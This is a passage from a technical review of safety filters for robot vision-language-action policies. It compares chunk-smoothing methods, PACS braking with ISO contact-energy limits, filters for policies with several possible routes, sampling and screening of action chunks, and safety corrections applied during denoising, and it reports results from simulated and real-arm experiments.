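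Another candidate is A2C2, which Agouzoul compared with real-time chunking and VLASH. It adds a small network that adjusts every action using the latest observation, so it could react to a filter's correction at the next step. In simulated control tasks with a delay of eight steps, A2C2 solved over 90% of episodes, while simple switching solved fewer than 40%. Its training covers old observations but not interventions by a filter, and its adjustments would also have to pass through the filter.

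A more direct remedy would be to run the filter on the committed actions in advance, using the current obstacle map. Real-time chunking would then freeze the corrected actions, and VLASH would sum them instead of the originals. A joint filter like the one in *LIBERO-Safety* makes this easy because it corrects the chunk before execution starts. The committed actions are then final unless an obstacle moves, in which case the forecast can still be wrong. The training-time variant might also perform poorly with corrected actions, since it learned to continue smooth demonstrations and a filter can stop the arm abruptly.

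Smoothing the join between chunks would not solve the problem. *Start Right, Arrive Right* (2026) notes that refitting a chunk without accounting for the executed actions can make the motion look less jerky but still leave a mismatch with those actions.

### FreeBar: a barrier without obstacles

FreeBar (October 2026) borrows the mathematics of control barrier functions to join chunks smoothly, and the name could suggest that it prevents collisions. It doesn't. In Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, the barrier measures how far the new chunk differs from the old one:

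B = −½ Σ w_i·‖Â_i − Ā_i‖²

Here Â is the estimate of the finished chunk during denoising, Ā is what remains of the old chunk, and the weights w_i decrease for later actions, as in real-time chunking. At each denoising step, FreeBar adds the smallest correction along the gradient of B that shrinks the mismatch fast enough. The required rate rises towards the end of denoising, so the constraint is looser at the start.

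Unlike the h of a collision filter, B has no term for obstacles. Its maximum is zero, which it reaches only when the new chunk matches the old one wherever the weights apply. A chunk can therefore reach this maximum even if it continues into a milk carton. Yu and colleagues describe the result as a decay of the mismatch under idealised conditions, not as a guarantee that the system stays in a safe set.

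FreeBar is faster than real-time chunking because its correction has a simple formula and needs no backpropagation. It added 7.7% to the inference time of the GR00T model, compared with 98% for real-time chunking. In simulated control tasks with a delay of four steps, the success rate was 68.3% with FreeBar, 61.4% with real-time chunking and 49.0% with simple switching.

A robot that uses FreeBar still needs a separate filter to avoid collisions, and the two can conflict. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FreeBar depends on a reliable reference from the old chunk. If the collision filter has just cancelled a move towards the carton, the reference still includes that move, and FreeBar steers the new chunk back towards it.

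## Braking along the path the policy chose

PACS, the filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (November 2025), slows or stops the arm but keeps it on the path in the policy's action chunk. Braking delays the arm, but staying on that path makes it less likely to reach positions absent from the training data. PACS is designed for moving obstacles, especially people, who usually move out of the way.

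They tested it mostly on diffusion policies, which are smaller networks that each learn a single task and generate action chunks from noise, much as a flow-matching VLA does. They also tested it on SmolVLA, a small VLA.

### Turning the chunk into a trajectory

On the real robot, each action is a small change in the joint angles. PACS starts from the current angles and adds up the changes to get a list of waypoints q̂₀, …, q̂_m. It then computes the fastest trajectory that passes through all of them:

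minimise t_m  subject to  q(t_k) = q̂_k for every k, and limits on joint position, velocity, acceleration and jerk

Here t_m is the time the arm reaches the last waypoint, and jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. The limits on the Franka arm were 1.25 to 2 rad/s for velocity, 10 rad/s² for acceleration and 400 rad/s³ for jerk.

Earlier braking filters accept only one goal, where the arm comes to rest, so when given a chunk they must either stop at every waypoint or skip some. Stopping at each one is slow. A joint turning at 1.25 rad/s covers 0.041 rad during one 33 ms action. If it has to start and end at rest, the same movement takes about 0.16 seconds under the limits above, nearly five times as long.

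A time-optimal trajectory also discards the policy's timing, so the designer controls the arm's speed by setting the limits. In a block-sorting task with nobody at the table, this shortened the average run from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds, and the success rate stayed at 93%. The faster timing might spoil a task that depends on speed, such as tossing an object into a bin, but the experiments did not include such a task.

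### Checking a stop at every step

Let p(r) be the joint angles at position r along the path. The arm's joint velocities are then

q̇ = p′(r) · ṙ

where ṙ is the speed along the path. Braking reduces ṙ to zero. All the joints slow down in proportion, so the arm stays on the path.

PACS can run its safety check 1,000 times a second. Each time, it takes the next short piece of the intended trajectory and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a stop. It then computes all the space the arm could occupy during this motion, allowing for tracking errors, and all the space the person could reach in the same time. To make this fast, it encloses the robot's links and the person's body parts in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. The arm executes the short piece if the two regions don't overlap or if any contact would be gentle enough. Otherwise, it follows the last braking manoeuvre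 that passed the check.

PACS uses reachability analysis that only has to cover the fraction of a second until the arm stops. One check takes 0.20 ms on average. Computing a new trajectory takes about 5 ms, but this happens only once per chunk.

Suppose a point on the arm is 50 cm from a joint that is turning at 1.25 rad/s, and the stop uses the same limits as the intended motion. The joint takes 0.15 seconds to stop, and the point travels 4.7 cm. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 24 cm in that time. If the two are heading straight for each other, the check needs a gap of about 29 cm, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay. If the joint is turning at half the speed, it stops in 0.09 seconds and a gap of 15 cm is enough.

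A failed check therefore does not always stop the arm completely. The arm executes the first step of the stop, which slows it slightly, so the next check starts with a shorter braking distance and may succeed. Over many steps, the arm slows as a person approaches and speeds up again as they leave.

In the hardware trials, a new chunk replaced the old one after six actions, or about 0.2 seconds. The new waypoints start from the arm's actual joint angles, so if braking has left the arm behind schedule, the system drops the unfinished actions. Braking also avoids the sideways error that a steering filter causes when actions are relative displacements.

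### Why a safe stop is always available

The proof comes from two earlier filters. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents it for a policy that outputs one goal at a time. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extends it to allow gentle contact. PACS uses SARA shield, the software by Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues.

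Suppose the filter already has a verified stop that begins at the arm's current state. It now checks a new motion, made up of a short piece of the intended trajectory followed by a new stop.

- If the check succeeds, the arm executes the short piece. This takes it to the state where the new stop begins, so it has a verified stop again.
- If the check fails, the arm executes the next part of the old stop. The remainder of that stop begins at the arm's new state and is still verified, because the original check covered everything the person could do until the arm came to rest.

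In both cases the arm has a verified stop at the next step. It starts the task at rest, and remaining at rest counts as a stop, so by induction it has a verified stop at every step. A CBF filter has no verified stop to fall back on when its QP has no solution.

The proof assumes that the sensors locate every part of the person within a known error and delay, that no body part approaches faster than a set speed (1.6 m/s in Thumm and colleagues' version), and that the arm follows its trajectory within a known error. Thumm and colleagues located people with a motion-tracking system. They say that depth cameras would also work, but the guarantee no longer holds if a camera misses a hand.

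The proof also counts a stationary arm as safe. This is reasonable for people, who can see the arm and stop, but it means PACS never moves the arm out of the way, so a bottle rolling across the table would still hit it.

### Keeping apart, or touching gently

PACS uses two modes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots that work alongside people. Its content has since moved into the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, as Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, note. One condition covers both modes:

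no overlap between the two sets of places,  or  E_robot ≤ E_limit

where E_robot is the kinetic energy that the arm could bring to a contact. In speed and separation monitoring, E_limit is zero, so the arm must be at rest before anyone could touch it. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch a person if the energy is below the threshold for pain or injury.

The threshold depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the person can move away. A hand caught between the gripper and the table tolerates much less than a hand in free space. The last column below gives the limits as speeds, calculated from E = ½mv² with an assumed effective mass of 4 kg. That assumption is based on the 4.3 kg that Thumm and colleagues calculated for a different arm.

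| Task | Possible contact | Energy limit | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | None allowed | 0 J | 0 |
| Handover | Hand, trapped | 0.014 J | 8 cm/s |
| Handover | Hand, free to move | 0.265 J | 36 cm/s |
| Feeding | Eye, free to move | 0.001 J | 2 cm/s |

The filter can use the higher limit only if it rules out trapping. SARA shield rules it out if the person can't reach the table or another fixed surface in time, if the gap between the robot and the surface is wider than the body part, or if the robot is moving away from the surface. It runs a similar test for a body part that could get caught between two links of the arm.

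Allowing gentle contact saves a lot of time. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks, and replayed the recordings next to a simulated arm. With separation monitoring, the arm covered 59.2% of the trajectory that it would have covered without a filter. With energy limits, it covered 82.3% when the filter treated every contact as trapping, and 92.6% when the filter distinguished trapping from other contact. In collision tests with a force sensor, no impact exceeded its limit.

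These limits apply only to the impact. If the arm traps someone, a separate mechanism has to release the pressure. Thumm and colleagues used a force sensor that triggered a reaction within 100 ms. They also assume that the person doesn't actively move into a harmful contact, because the energy calculation includes only the robot's speed.

SARA shield limits the energy of all motion that could reach the contact, including motion in harmless directions. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) limits only the energy directed at the expected contact. With the same energy limit, its filter allowed about four times the peak speed of a filter that limits total energy. However, it requires the direction in which the contact would occur.

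The industrial standard ISO 10218-2 excludes healthcare and aids for physically impaired people (ISO, 2025), so meeting an energy limit does not make a feeding robot compliant with it.

### Hiding the arm's speed from the policy

Braking keeps the arm in familiar positions, but it can still produce an unfamiliar speed. People who record demonstrations rarely stop halfway through a reach. If the policy observes joint velocities, a stationary arm in the middle of the table is therefore an unusual input.

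The policy might then fail to start moving again. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this "inertia problem" in self-driving cars. In the training recordings, a stopped car usually stayed stopped for the next moment, so a driving policy that observes the car's speed can learn to keep a stopped car stopped, even though the speed was not the reason for the recorded action.

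PACS therefore requires a policy that observes only camera images and joint angles. A single image and a set of joint angles are almost the same whether or not the arm is moving, so the policy proposes the next part of the reach either way. This condition is easy to meet because many recent VLAs already leave out velocity.

Removing one input may not be enough if another reveals the same information. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a policy for a flying robot relied on its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. Two successive positions can also reveal speed. The policies in PACS's simulations received the last two gripper poses and still performed as well with braking as without it. Hiding velocity may therefore matter less than PACS's developers suppose, at least for short stops, but they did not test the same policy with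 and without velocity.

### Results in simulation

The simulations used three tasks from the robomimic benchmark: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can (Can) and placing a square nut on a peg (Square). A ball moved across the tabletop in fixed patterns. The table shows success rates over 100 runs per task.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control of the gripper, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
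| PACS trajectories, filter off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| PACS, separation | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, limited contact | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| One action at a time, separation | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| CBF filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Braking itself barely reduced success, which was 0.70 with the filter off and 0.69 with it on. Treating each action separately made no difference on the easy Lift task but sharply reduced success on the other two, which supports planning through the whole chunk.

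The first row shows a drop in success that the comparison with the filter off leaves out. These policies output gripper poses, which PACS had to convert into joint angles, and success fell from 0.91 to 0.70 before any filtering. The developers attribute most of the drop to small conversion errors. The two set-ups also differed in how many actions they executed per chunk and how long they applied each one, so the conversion may not be the only cause. A policy that outputs joint angles directly doesn't need this conversion.

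The CBF filter's score of 0.04 is surprisingly low. Even on Lift, where the policy rarely failed without a filter, it succeeded in only 11 of 100 runs with this one. The developers attribute this to unfamiliar states, and a ball that keeps crossing the work area would often make the filter push the gripper off course. Steering doesn't always lower success this much. In four of Agarwal's tests with moving hazards, a steering filter lowered the task success of π0.5 by only 1 to 7 percentage points, though those hazards moved at just 5 cm/s and π0.5 is a much larger model. The low score in the table is probably due as much to this CBF filter, policy and scene as to steering in general.

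### Results with people

The developers tested three tasks on a real Franka arm. In sorting, the robot put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones from the same table. In handover, it took a block from a person's moving hand. In feeding, it put a fork with food into a mouth and pulled the fork out. For the measured feeding runs, the mouth was a hole in a printed face. Each row of the results table covers 30 runs per setting.

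| Task | Policy | Success, filter off | Success, PACS | Time in violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Diffusion policy | 0.77 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Handover | Diffusion policy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 32% |
| Handover | SmolVLA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 41% |
| Feeding | Diffusion policy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 85% |

The success rates with and without PACS differ by at most one run in 30. No run with PACS had a violation, but every run without it had at least one, so the safe success rate without PACS was zero.

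A violation here means that the robot and a person could have touched at more than the permitted energy, given how fast people can move, whether or not they did. PACS enforces this condition, so its zero violations mainly confirm that the software and the arm worked as designed. The more informative result is that people could work at the table without making the policy fail more often.

Evidence on VLAs is limited. SmolVLA struggled with sorting and feeding even without filtering, so the developers tested PACS with it only on handover. They also filmed the feeding task with a real person but reported no success rate.

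In the sorting task, PACS completed 24 of 30 runs (0.80) and a CBF filter completed 13 (0.43), a difference too large to attribute to chance. Plots of the gripper's path show the CBF filter pushing it outside the area covered by the demonstrations, and it often failed to recover. The CBF filter was fast enough, at 0.64 ms per step. The developers left it out of the handover and feeding tests because CBF filters are better suited to tasks without contact. In a handover, a filter that keeps the gripper away from a person would also keep it away from the block in the person's hand.

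### When braking is not enough

If a milk carton is in the path, PACS can stop the arm in front of it but can't steer the arm around it. The arm then stalls, as it can with AEGIS. PACS's developers leave the handling of static obstacles for future work.

Wilkinson and colleagues' results on SafeLIBERO indicate that a perfect braking filter would stop the arm in most of the episodes where π0.5 collides, so the safe success rate would stay near the unfiltered 18.3% unless the policy changed its route. VLPSA, which steers, reached 52.1%. Huang and colleagues make the same objection to braking and let their filter steer, but they needed more varied demonstrations to keep the policy competent afterwards.

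Waiting can also greatly slow a task when the obstacle is a person who stays nearby. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm repeating a fixed pick-and-place motion beside a recorded person for 15,000 seconds. One controller, which could only slow the arm down, assumed that the person was approaching at 1.6 m/s, allowed for a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and kept a final gap of 25 cm. The arm could therefore approach a person 1 m away at up to 0.56 m/s and had to stand still at 49 cm. It completed 41 laps with this controller and 994 with a CBF controller that could leave the path.

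Some of that difference comes from the CBF controller's less pessimistic prediction of the person's motion rather than from steering. The arm was also following a fixed trajectory, so leaving the path could not cause the errors it might cause in a learned policy. But the CBF controller made large detours, and Parma and colleagues warn that these could make the arm hit nearby equipment or confuse the person.

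Braking therefore suits obstacles that soon move away, tasks that involve touching a person, policies trained on few ways of doing the task, and cramped spaces, where a detour might cause another collision. Steering suits objects that stay on the path, hazards that come towards the arm, and tasks that can't wait, such as returning a ping-pong serve.

A single filter can both brake and steer. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), a wheeled robot under a constant command to drive forward stopped for a person crossing its path but steered around a static obstacle. Parma and colleagues' second controller, built for an arm, makes a similar compromise. It can slow down along the path and also leave it, but only within a fixed tolerance for each joint. If it finds no safe motion, it brakes as hard as the motors allow. In simulation, its average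 deviation from the path was 63% smaller than the CBF controller's. With a VLA, the tolerance could be set to match the spread of the demonstrations, though no one appears to have tried this.

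## When the policy has several ways to do the task

A policy that has learned to pass an obstacle on either side assigns probability to both routes. But each call returns one chunk, and the filter receives only that chunk. If the chunk follows a blocked route, the QP solves for the nearest safe motion, which may lie between the two routes, where the policy would almost never go.

### The nearest safe action can be an unlikely one

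Let x be the sideways position at which the gripper passes an obstacle, in centimetres. The policy goes right, at about +10, with probability 0.7 and left, at about −10, with probability 0.3. Each route has a spread (standard deviation) of 2 cm:

p(x) = 0.7·N(x; 10, 2²) + 0.3·N(x; −10, 2²)

where N(x; μ, σ²) is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The obstacle blocks the right-hand route and much of the middle, so only positions at or below −5 are safe.

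Suppose the policy proposes +10. The nearest safe position is −5, at the obstacle's edge. The most probable safe position is −10, in the middle of the left-hand route, and the ratio of the two densities is

p(−10)/p(−5) ≈ e^(5²/(2·2²)) = e^3.125 ≈ 23

Even when the policy goes left, it passes to the right of −5 only about once in 160 chunks. With the filter in place, about 70% of all chunks end up at exactly −5. The gripper then skims the obstacle, and the policy has to continue from a position it has rarely seen in training. (If the command points straight at the obstacle, the gripper may simply stall.)

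### A filter that considers every mode

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give the filter all of the policy's options at once. They describe the options as a Gaussian mixture over whole trajectories:

P(x) = Σ_m α_m · N(x; μ_m, Σ_m)

Here x is the sequence of predicted states. Each mode m has a weight α_m, a typical trajectory μ_m and a covariance Σ_m, which describes how much the policy varies around that trajectory. The filter looks for a safe trajectory whose distribution Q is as close as possible to P, and measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

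KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log Q(x) − log P(x)]

KL(Q‖P) is an average over Q, so it is large if Q puts probability where P has very little. Ignoring one of P's modes increases it much less. For instance, if Q matches the left-hand route exactly, the divergence is only log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. Minimising the divergence therefore pushes Q into a single mode.

The opposite choice, KL(P‖Q), averages over P and penalises Q for missing anything the policy might do. A narrow Gaussian then fits best when centred on the policy's average action. In the example this is +4, which is on neither route. With the safety limit, the best centre is −5, the same poor answer the nearest-action filter gives.

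The filter has to output one trajectory x̂, so Jun and Joa make Q a Gaussian around x̂ with a small variance ε. The divergence then splits into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = −H(Q) − E_Q[log P(x)]

The entropy H(Q) depends on ε but is the same for every x̂, so it doesn't affect the choice. As ε shrinks to zero, the second part approaches −log P(x̂). What remains is a maximum-likelihood problem:

minimise −log P(x̂)  subject to the robot's dynamics, its input limits and the safety constraints

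The filter thus picks the safe trajectory to which the policy assigns the highest probability, which in the example is −10. At every time step, it solves this problem and executes the first action. The size of the problem doesn't grow with the number of modes.

This filter changes routes only when staying on the current one would require a large correction. Suppose the obstacle is smaller and the gripper can stay on the right if it moves d cm to the left of +10. The density there is proportional to 0.7·e^(−d²/8), compared with 0.3 in the middle of the left-hand route, so the right-hand route remains the better choice until d exceeds 2.6 cm.

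If the safe limit is +5, the best answer is therefore −10. But a solver that starts at +5 and improves its answer in small steps will stay there, because the density falls towards the middle before it rises again on the left. Jun and Joa's solver has this limitation, and they note that all their results are local solutions.

They also prove that the best trajectory under the full mixture is at least as probable as any that comes from filtering each mode separately, because the mixture is a sum of non-negative terms and is never smaller than any one of them. The theorem holds only for the global optimum, and a probable trajectory can still fail at the task.

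### How much return the filter can cost

Jun and Joa give a bound on how much the filter can reduce the policy's return J, which is the total reward with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

J(filtered) ≥ J(original) − √2·γ·A_max·√δ / (1 − γ)²

A_max is the most that a single action can be better or worse than the policy's average choice. The constant δ is the largest KL divergence between the filtered and original policies in any state. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality and δ to limit how often the two policies act differently, then uses a standard lemma to convert that limit into a bound on lost return.

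The bound on lost performance shrinks as the filter changes the policy less, but it is weak. With γ = 0.99, a common value, the factor in front of A_max·√δ is about 14,000. The same lemma gives a cruder limit of A_max/(1 − γ), or 100·A_max, however much the filter intervenes. The new bound improves on this only if δ is below about 0.00005, which corresponds to a shift of 0.2 mm for an action with a spread of 2 cm.

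The bound also assumes that δ is finite, but this filter outputs a single trajectory, and the KL divergence of a single point from a continuous distribution is infinite. The infinite entropy term doesn't affect comparisons between candidate trajectories, but it makes the bound on the return uninformative. The bound is best read as an argument for staying close to the policy, and the evidence that this filter preserves performance comes from the experiments.

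### The parking tests

The tests used a simulated car in a 30 by 20 m car park with four parking spots. Jun and Joa trained one reinforcement-learning policy for each spot and combined the four into a weighted mixture. A formula gave more weight to spots near the car and in front of it. There were two layouts, each with 50 starting positions. The spots with the highest initial weights were accessible in one layout and blocked by a wall in the other. A run succeeded if the car reached any of the four spots within 50 seconds without a collision.

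One baseline, the single-mode filter, follows only the mode with the highest weight. The other, the parallel filter, corrects each mode separately and executes the result with the highest predicted return over the planning horizon.

| Layout and planning horizon | Single-mode filter | Parallel filter | Mixture filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked, 1 s | 0/50 | 0/50 | 48/50 |
| Blocked, 2 s | 0/50 | 0/50 | 50/50 |
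| Open, 1 s | 0/50 | 0/50 | 50/50 |
| Open, 2 s | 50/50 | 17/50 | 49/50 |

No filtered run had a collision, so runs failed only because the car stopped or ran out of time. At the longer horizon, the mixture filter succeeded in 99 of 100 runs, the single-mode filter in 50 and the parallel filter in 17.

The benefit of the mixture filter is clearest in the blocked layout, where it sent the car to a spot on the other side, while the single-mode filter kept the car safe by stopping it near the wall. In the open layout with the longer horizon, the single-mode filter did as well as the mixture filter and earned a slightly higher return, so the mixture adds little when the preferred mode is available.

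The parallel filter's failures are harder to interpret. It also had access to the open routes, but Jun and Joa explain that its predicted return didn't capture what would happen after the horizon. A closer comparison would have chosen among the separately filtered modes by their probability under the mixture. When the modes are far apart, as in the two-route example, that rule gives almost the same answer as filtering the full mixture, so the mixture filter's only remaining advantage is speed. With four modes, the mixture filter took about 80 ms per step and the parallel filter took 237 to 351 ms.

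These results concern a car with four small policies, not a VLA. The car needed a new command every 100 ms, so 80 ms was fast enough, but an arm that receives 20 commands a second has only 50 ms for each. Jun and Joa also don't guarantee that a safe trajectory found at one step will be followed by another at the next.

### What a VLA offers instead of a mixture

A flow-matching VLA outputs sampled action chunks, not a list of its modes and their weights, and it has no simple formula for the probability of a given chunk. A designer could estimate the modes and weights by drawing many chunks and fitting a mixture to them, but this takes time and can miss a rare mode.

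It is also unclear how often a VLA has several modes at a single moment. In *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026) drew many action chunks from each of two VLAs, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and GR00T N1.5, at 300 fixed observations. A single Gaussian fitted the movements well. Its errors for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 were close to those expected from the limited number of samples, and its errors for GR00T were somewhat larger. When they replaced each model's sampling procedure with a Gaussian, average success on 50 simulated kitchen tasks fell only from 58.2% to 57.6% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and from 23.1% to 21.9% for GR00T.

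Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, looked for separate modes where they seemed most likely to occur. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, they chose a state in which going left and going right were equally good, but all the sampled trajectories went to the same side. On this task and two others, executing the average of 64 samples lowered the success rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Averaging should have lowered it much more if the samples had been split between two incompatible routes.

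According to *VFP* (2025), ordinary flow-matching policies often average the demonstrated routes around an obstacle and produce a path that matches none of them. Soh and Lim (2026) prove in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* that a flow-matching policy that keeps both a left and a right route also produces some forbidden actions between them. The policy turns noise into actions continuously, so a small change in the noise produces a small change in the action. If some noise leads left and some leads right, noise in between must lead to those forbidden actions.

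Suppose a one-dimensional action has two equally likely routes separated by a forbidden gap 10 cm wide, and the action changes by at most 20 cm per unit of noise. At least half a unit in the middle of the noise distribution then maps into the gap, so at least about 20% of samples are forbidden. If the action can change by 200 cm per unit, this minimum falls to about 2%. More data doesn't remove the problem, but the policy can avoid it by dropping one route or by making a discrete choice between the two before it generates the motion. The discrete choice would also give a mixture filter the list of modes it needs.

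If the chunks form a single Gaussian, the mismatch between the filter and the policy mostly disappears. The most probable safe chunk is the nearest one, provided the filter measures distance in each direction relative to the policy's spread in that direction. An ordinary QP is then a reasonable approximation.

Even when the policy's action distribution has a single peak at each step, the robot can take different routes from one episode to the next. Saied and colleagues constructed an example in which the distribution at every step is Gaussian, yet 128 runs from the same start split between the two sides of an obstacle because small random deviations grow as the robot moves. A filter that shifts the gripper slightly before the routes separate might therefore determine which route the robot takes.

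### Drawing several chunks and keeping a good one

A VLA can supply alternatives without an explicit mixture, because the system can call it again with new noise. In the two-route example, each draw has about a 30% chance of being safe. The chance that at least one is safe is 83% with five draws and 99.7% with sixteen. If the left-hand route had a probability of only 1%, these figures would be 5% and 15%. When a draw is safe, the robot executes the policy's proposed motion without correction.

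Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *Pre-VLA*. A trained network takes the instruction, the image, the robot's state and a proposed chunk of five actions, and estimates the probability that the chunk is valid. If the estimate is below 0.275, the system has the VLA generate another chunk. After five rejections, it executes the rejected chunk with the highest predicted advantage, meaning the one expected to improve the robot's prospects most. It doesn't check any chunks during the first 20 steps of an episode.

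With the RynnVLA-002 model on the four LIBERO suites, this raised the average success rate from 30.79% to 37.62%, over 10,000 episodes per suite. Choosing at random among five chunks gave no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the check, not the extra draws. The starting success rate was low (1.1% in the Object suite), but success also rose from 86.5% to 90.7% on six tasks that the model already did well.

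Each check takes 183.9 ms on average. With the additional draws, the average inference time per step rose from 614 to 1,098 ms. At 20 commands a second, five actions last only 250 ms, so an arm would spend most of its time waiting.

Pre-VLA screens for the quality of an action more than for its safety. Its training labels come from a reinforcement-learning critic, a network that estimates the future reward from a state. A chunk counts as valid if its advantage is above a threshold. Collisions and dropped objects lower the score, but so does a harmless movement that makes no progress. Sun and colleagues report no collision rate, and the fallback can execute a chunk that the check has just rejected. The result is evidence that screening chunks can improve task success, but not that it prevents collisions.

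Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, aim the check at safety itself. Their score relies on the fact that, over a long run, the probability that no failure has yet occurred shrinks by a nearly constant factor per step:

P(no failure by step t) ≈ c·φ(x)·γ^t

Here γ describes the policy as a whole (not the discount factor used above), c is a constant, and φ(x) measures how safe the starting state x is compared with others. A similar function scores each action in a given state. The method learns both functions from recorded motion and, at run time, executes only candidates that score well enough. Jang and colleagues tested it on a real UR3 arm preparing food.

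Resampling fails when all the policy's proposals share a fault. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this on π0.5 by running each proposed chunk in an exact copy of the simulator. A chunk was unsafe if, for example, it pushed an unrelated object more than 5 mm or tilted a carried object too far. Among decisions where the first chunk was unsafe, none of 64 chunks was safe in 43% of cases on LIBERO-Spatial and 44% on LIBERO-10.

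Drawing more chunks rarely helped in those cases. Across 171 decisions where 64 samples had failed, another 64 produced a safe chunk only 6.4% of the time, while small systematic changes to the first chunk produced one 76.6% of the time. This fits the finding that a VLA's chunks tend to cluster, and it is a good reason to keep a filter that can correct an action as well as one that can reject it.

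Bolla also found that trained critics could identify dangerous situations but ranked 16 chunks proposed in the same situation barely better than chance. Pre-VLA's check may have some of the same weakness. It caught 98% of invalid chunks in a test set, but the set covers many situations, and some are easy to recognise as bad whatever the robot does next. The check's advantage over random choice suggests that it can tell chunks apart to some extent, at least by quality. Choosing between chunks by predicting their outcomes with a learned world model has the same ranking problem.

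A system can also search deliberately for suitable input noise. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) adjusts the policy's input noise until the resulting chunk satisfies the constraint, without changing the policy. The final chunk is still one the policy can generate, although it may come from very unlikely noise. The method works with policies that generate a chunk in one step, because each adjustment then requires only one pass through the network.

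### Switching routes between chunks

Each call to the policy starts from fresh noise, so consecutive action chunks may take different routes. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* points out that both routes can be valid continuations of the same past, and that the harm comes from jumping between them.

*Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a policy switches modes between consecutive chunks on a simulated obstacle-avoidance task, where each route counts as a separate mode. With a small diffusion policy, 3.97% of consecutive pairs of chunks switched routes while passing the same obstacle. If switches were independent, a run with ten such pairs would have a one-in-three chance of containing at least one switch.

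To reduce switching, Wu and colleagues carry part of the noise over from one call to the next, shifted by the number of actions the robot has executed, and train the policy with noise of this kind. The switching rate fell to 3.17%, and successes rose from 351 to 379 out of 480 runs. The improvement is modest and may come partly from smoother joins between chunks as well as from fewer switches. They also worked backwards from recorded motions to the noise from which π0.5 would have generated them. This noise was very similar within an episode (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical) and almost unrelated between episodes (0.04), so drawing fresh noise at every call discards the continuity within an episode.

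*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, draws several action chunks and favours those close to the previous decision. It also favours chunks that resemble samples from a stronger version of the policy more than samples from a weaker one. This lets the robot replan often without constantly changing its strategy.

A safety filter can also cause switches between routes. In the first example, filtering changes a right-hand chunk to −5 and leaves a left-hand chunk at −10. If the policy's preferences stayed the same, the target would jump between these two values in 42% of consecutive pairs. In practice, each new image shows the gripper further along one route, which should make the policy more consistent.

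The mixture filter avoids these jumps because it returns −10 whichever chunk the policy draws. But it can jump when two modes are almost equally good. With a safe limit of +7.5, it stays on the right at +7.5. With a limit of +7.3, the correction exceeds 2.6 cm and the filter switches to −10. An error of 2 mm in the obstacle's measured edge can therefore move the target by more than 17 cm. A local solver that starts from its previous answer would tend to stay on the same route, which may prevent harmful switches as well as useful ones. Jun and Joa don't report how often their filter changed modes.

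Favouring chunks close to the previous one can also keep the robot on a blocked route, as real-time chunking can. A system that draws several chunks could avoid this by discarding the unsafe ones and then choosing the one most consistent with the previous chunk. If all of them are unsafe, the system still needs a filter that can correct the motion or stop the arm.

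## Correcting the chunk while it is being generated

In the earlier example with the block and the milk carton, filtering the finished chunk left the gripper 3 cm off target. The filter can instead correct the chunk while it is still partly noise. The network then receives the corrected chunk at the next denoising step and may add the missing 3 cm to a later action.

In a flow-matching VLA, such a correction fits naturally between two denoising steps. As *MambaAct* (2026) explains, models like π0.5 process the images and the instruction once per call, then run a separate action network at each denoising step, commonly ten times.

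The idea began with path planners. SafeDiffuser (Xiao et al., 2023) solved a barrier program at every denoising step of a diffusion-based planner. *Safe Flow Matching* (2025) did the same with flow matching. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applied the idea to π0.5 without retraining the model.

### One guided denoising step

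The model generates ten actions in ten denoising steps. At each step, the method does the following:

1. It takes the network's usual denoising step.
2. It reads the partial chunk as if it were finished and adds up the velocities to predict the gripper's positions, p_j = p_0 + Δt·(a_1 + … + a_j), for j from 1 to 10.
3. At each position it computes B_j, the distance from an ellipsoid around the gripper to a sphere around the obstacle, minus a 1 cm margin.
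4. It tests whether B_j ≥ (1 − γ)·B_{j−1} for every j. If so, the chunk goes on to the next denoising step unchanged.
5. Otherwise, it finds the smallest correction δ that makes the whole path pass:

min ‖δ‖²  subject to  B_j(a + δ) ≥ (1 − γ)·B_{j−1}(a + δ),  j = 1, …, 10

6. It adds δ to the chunk and continues denoising.

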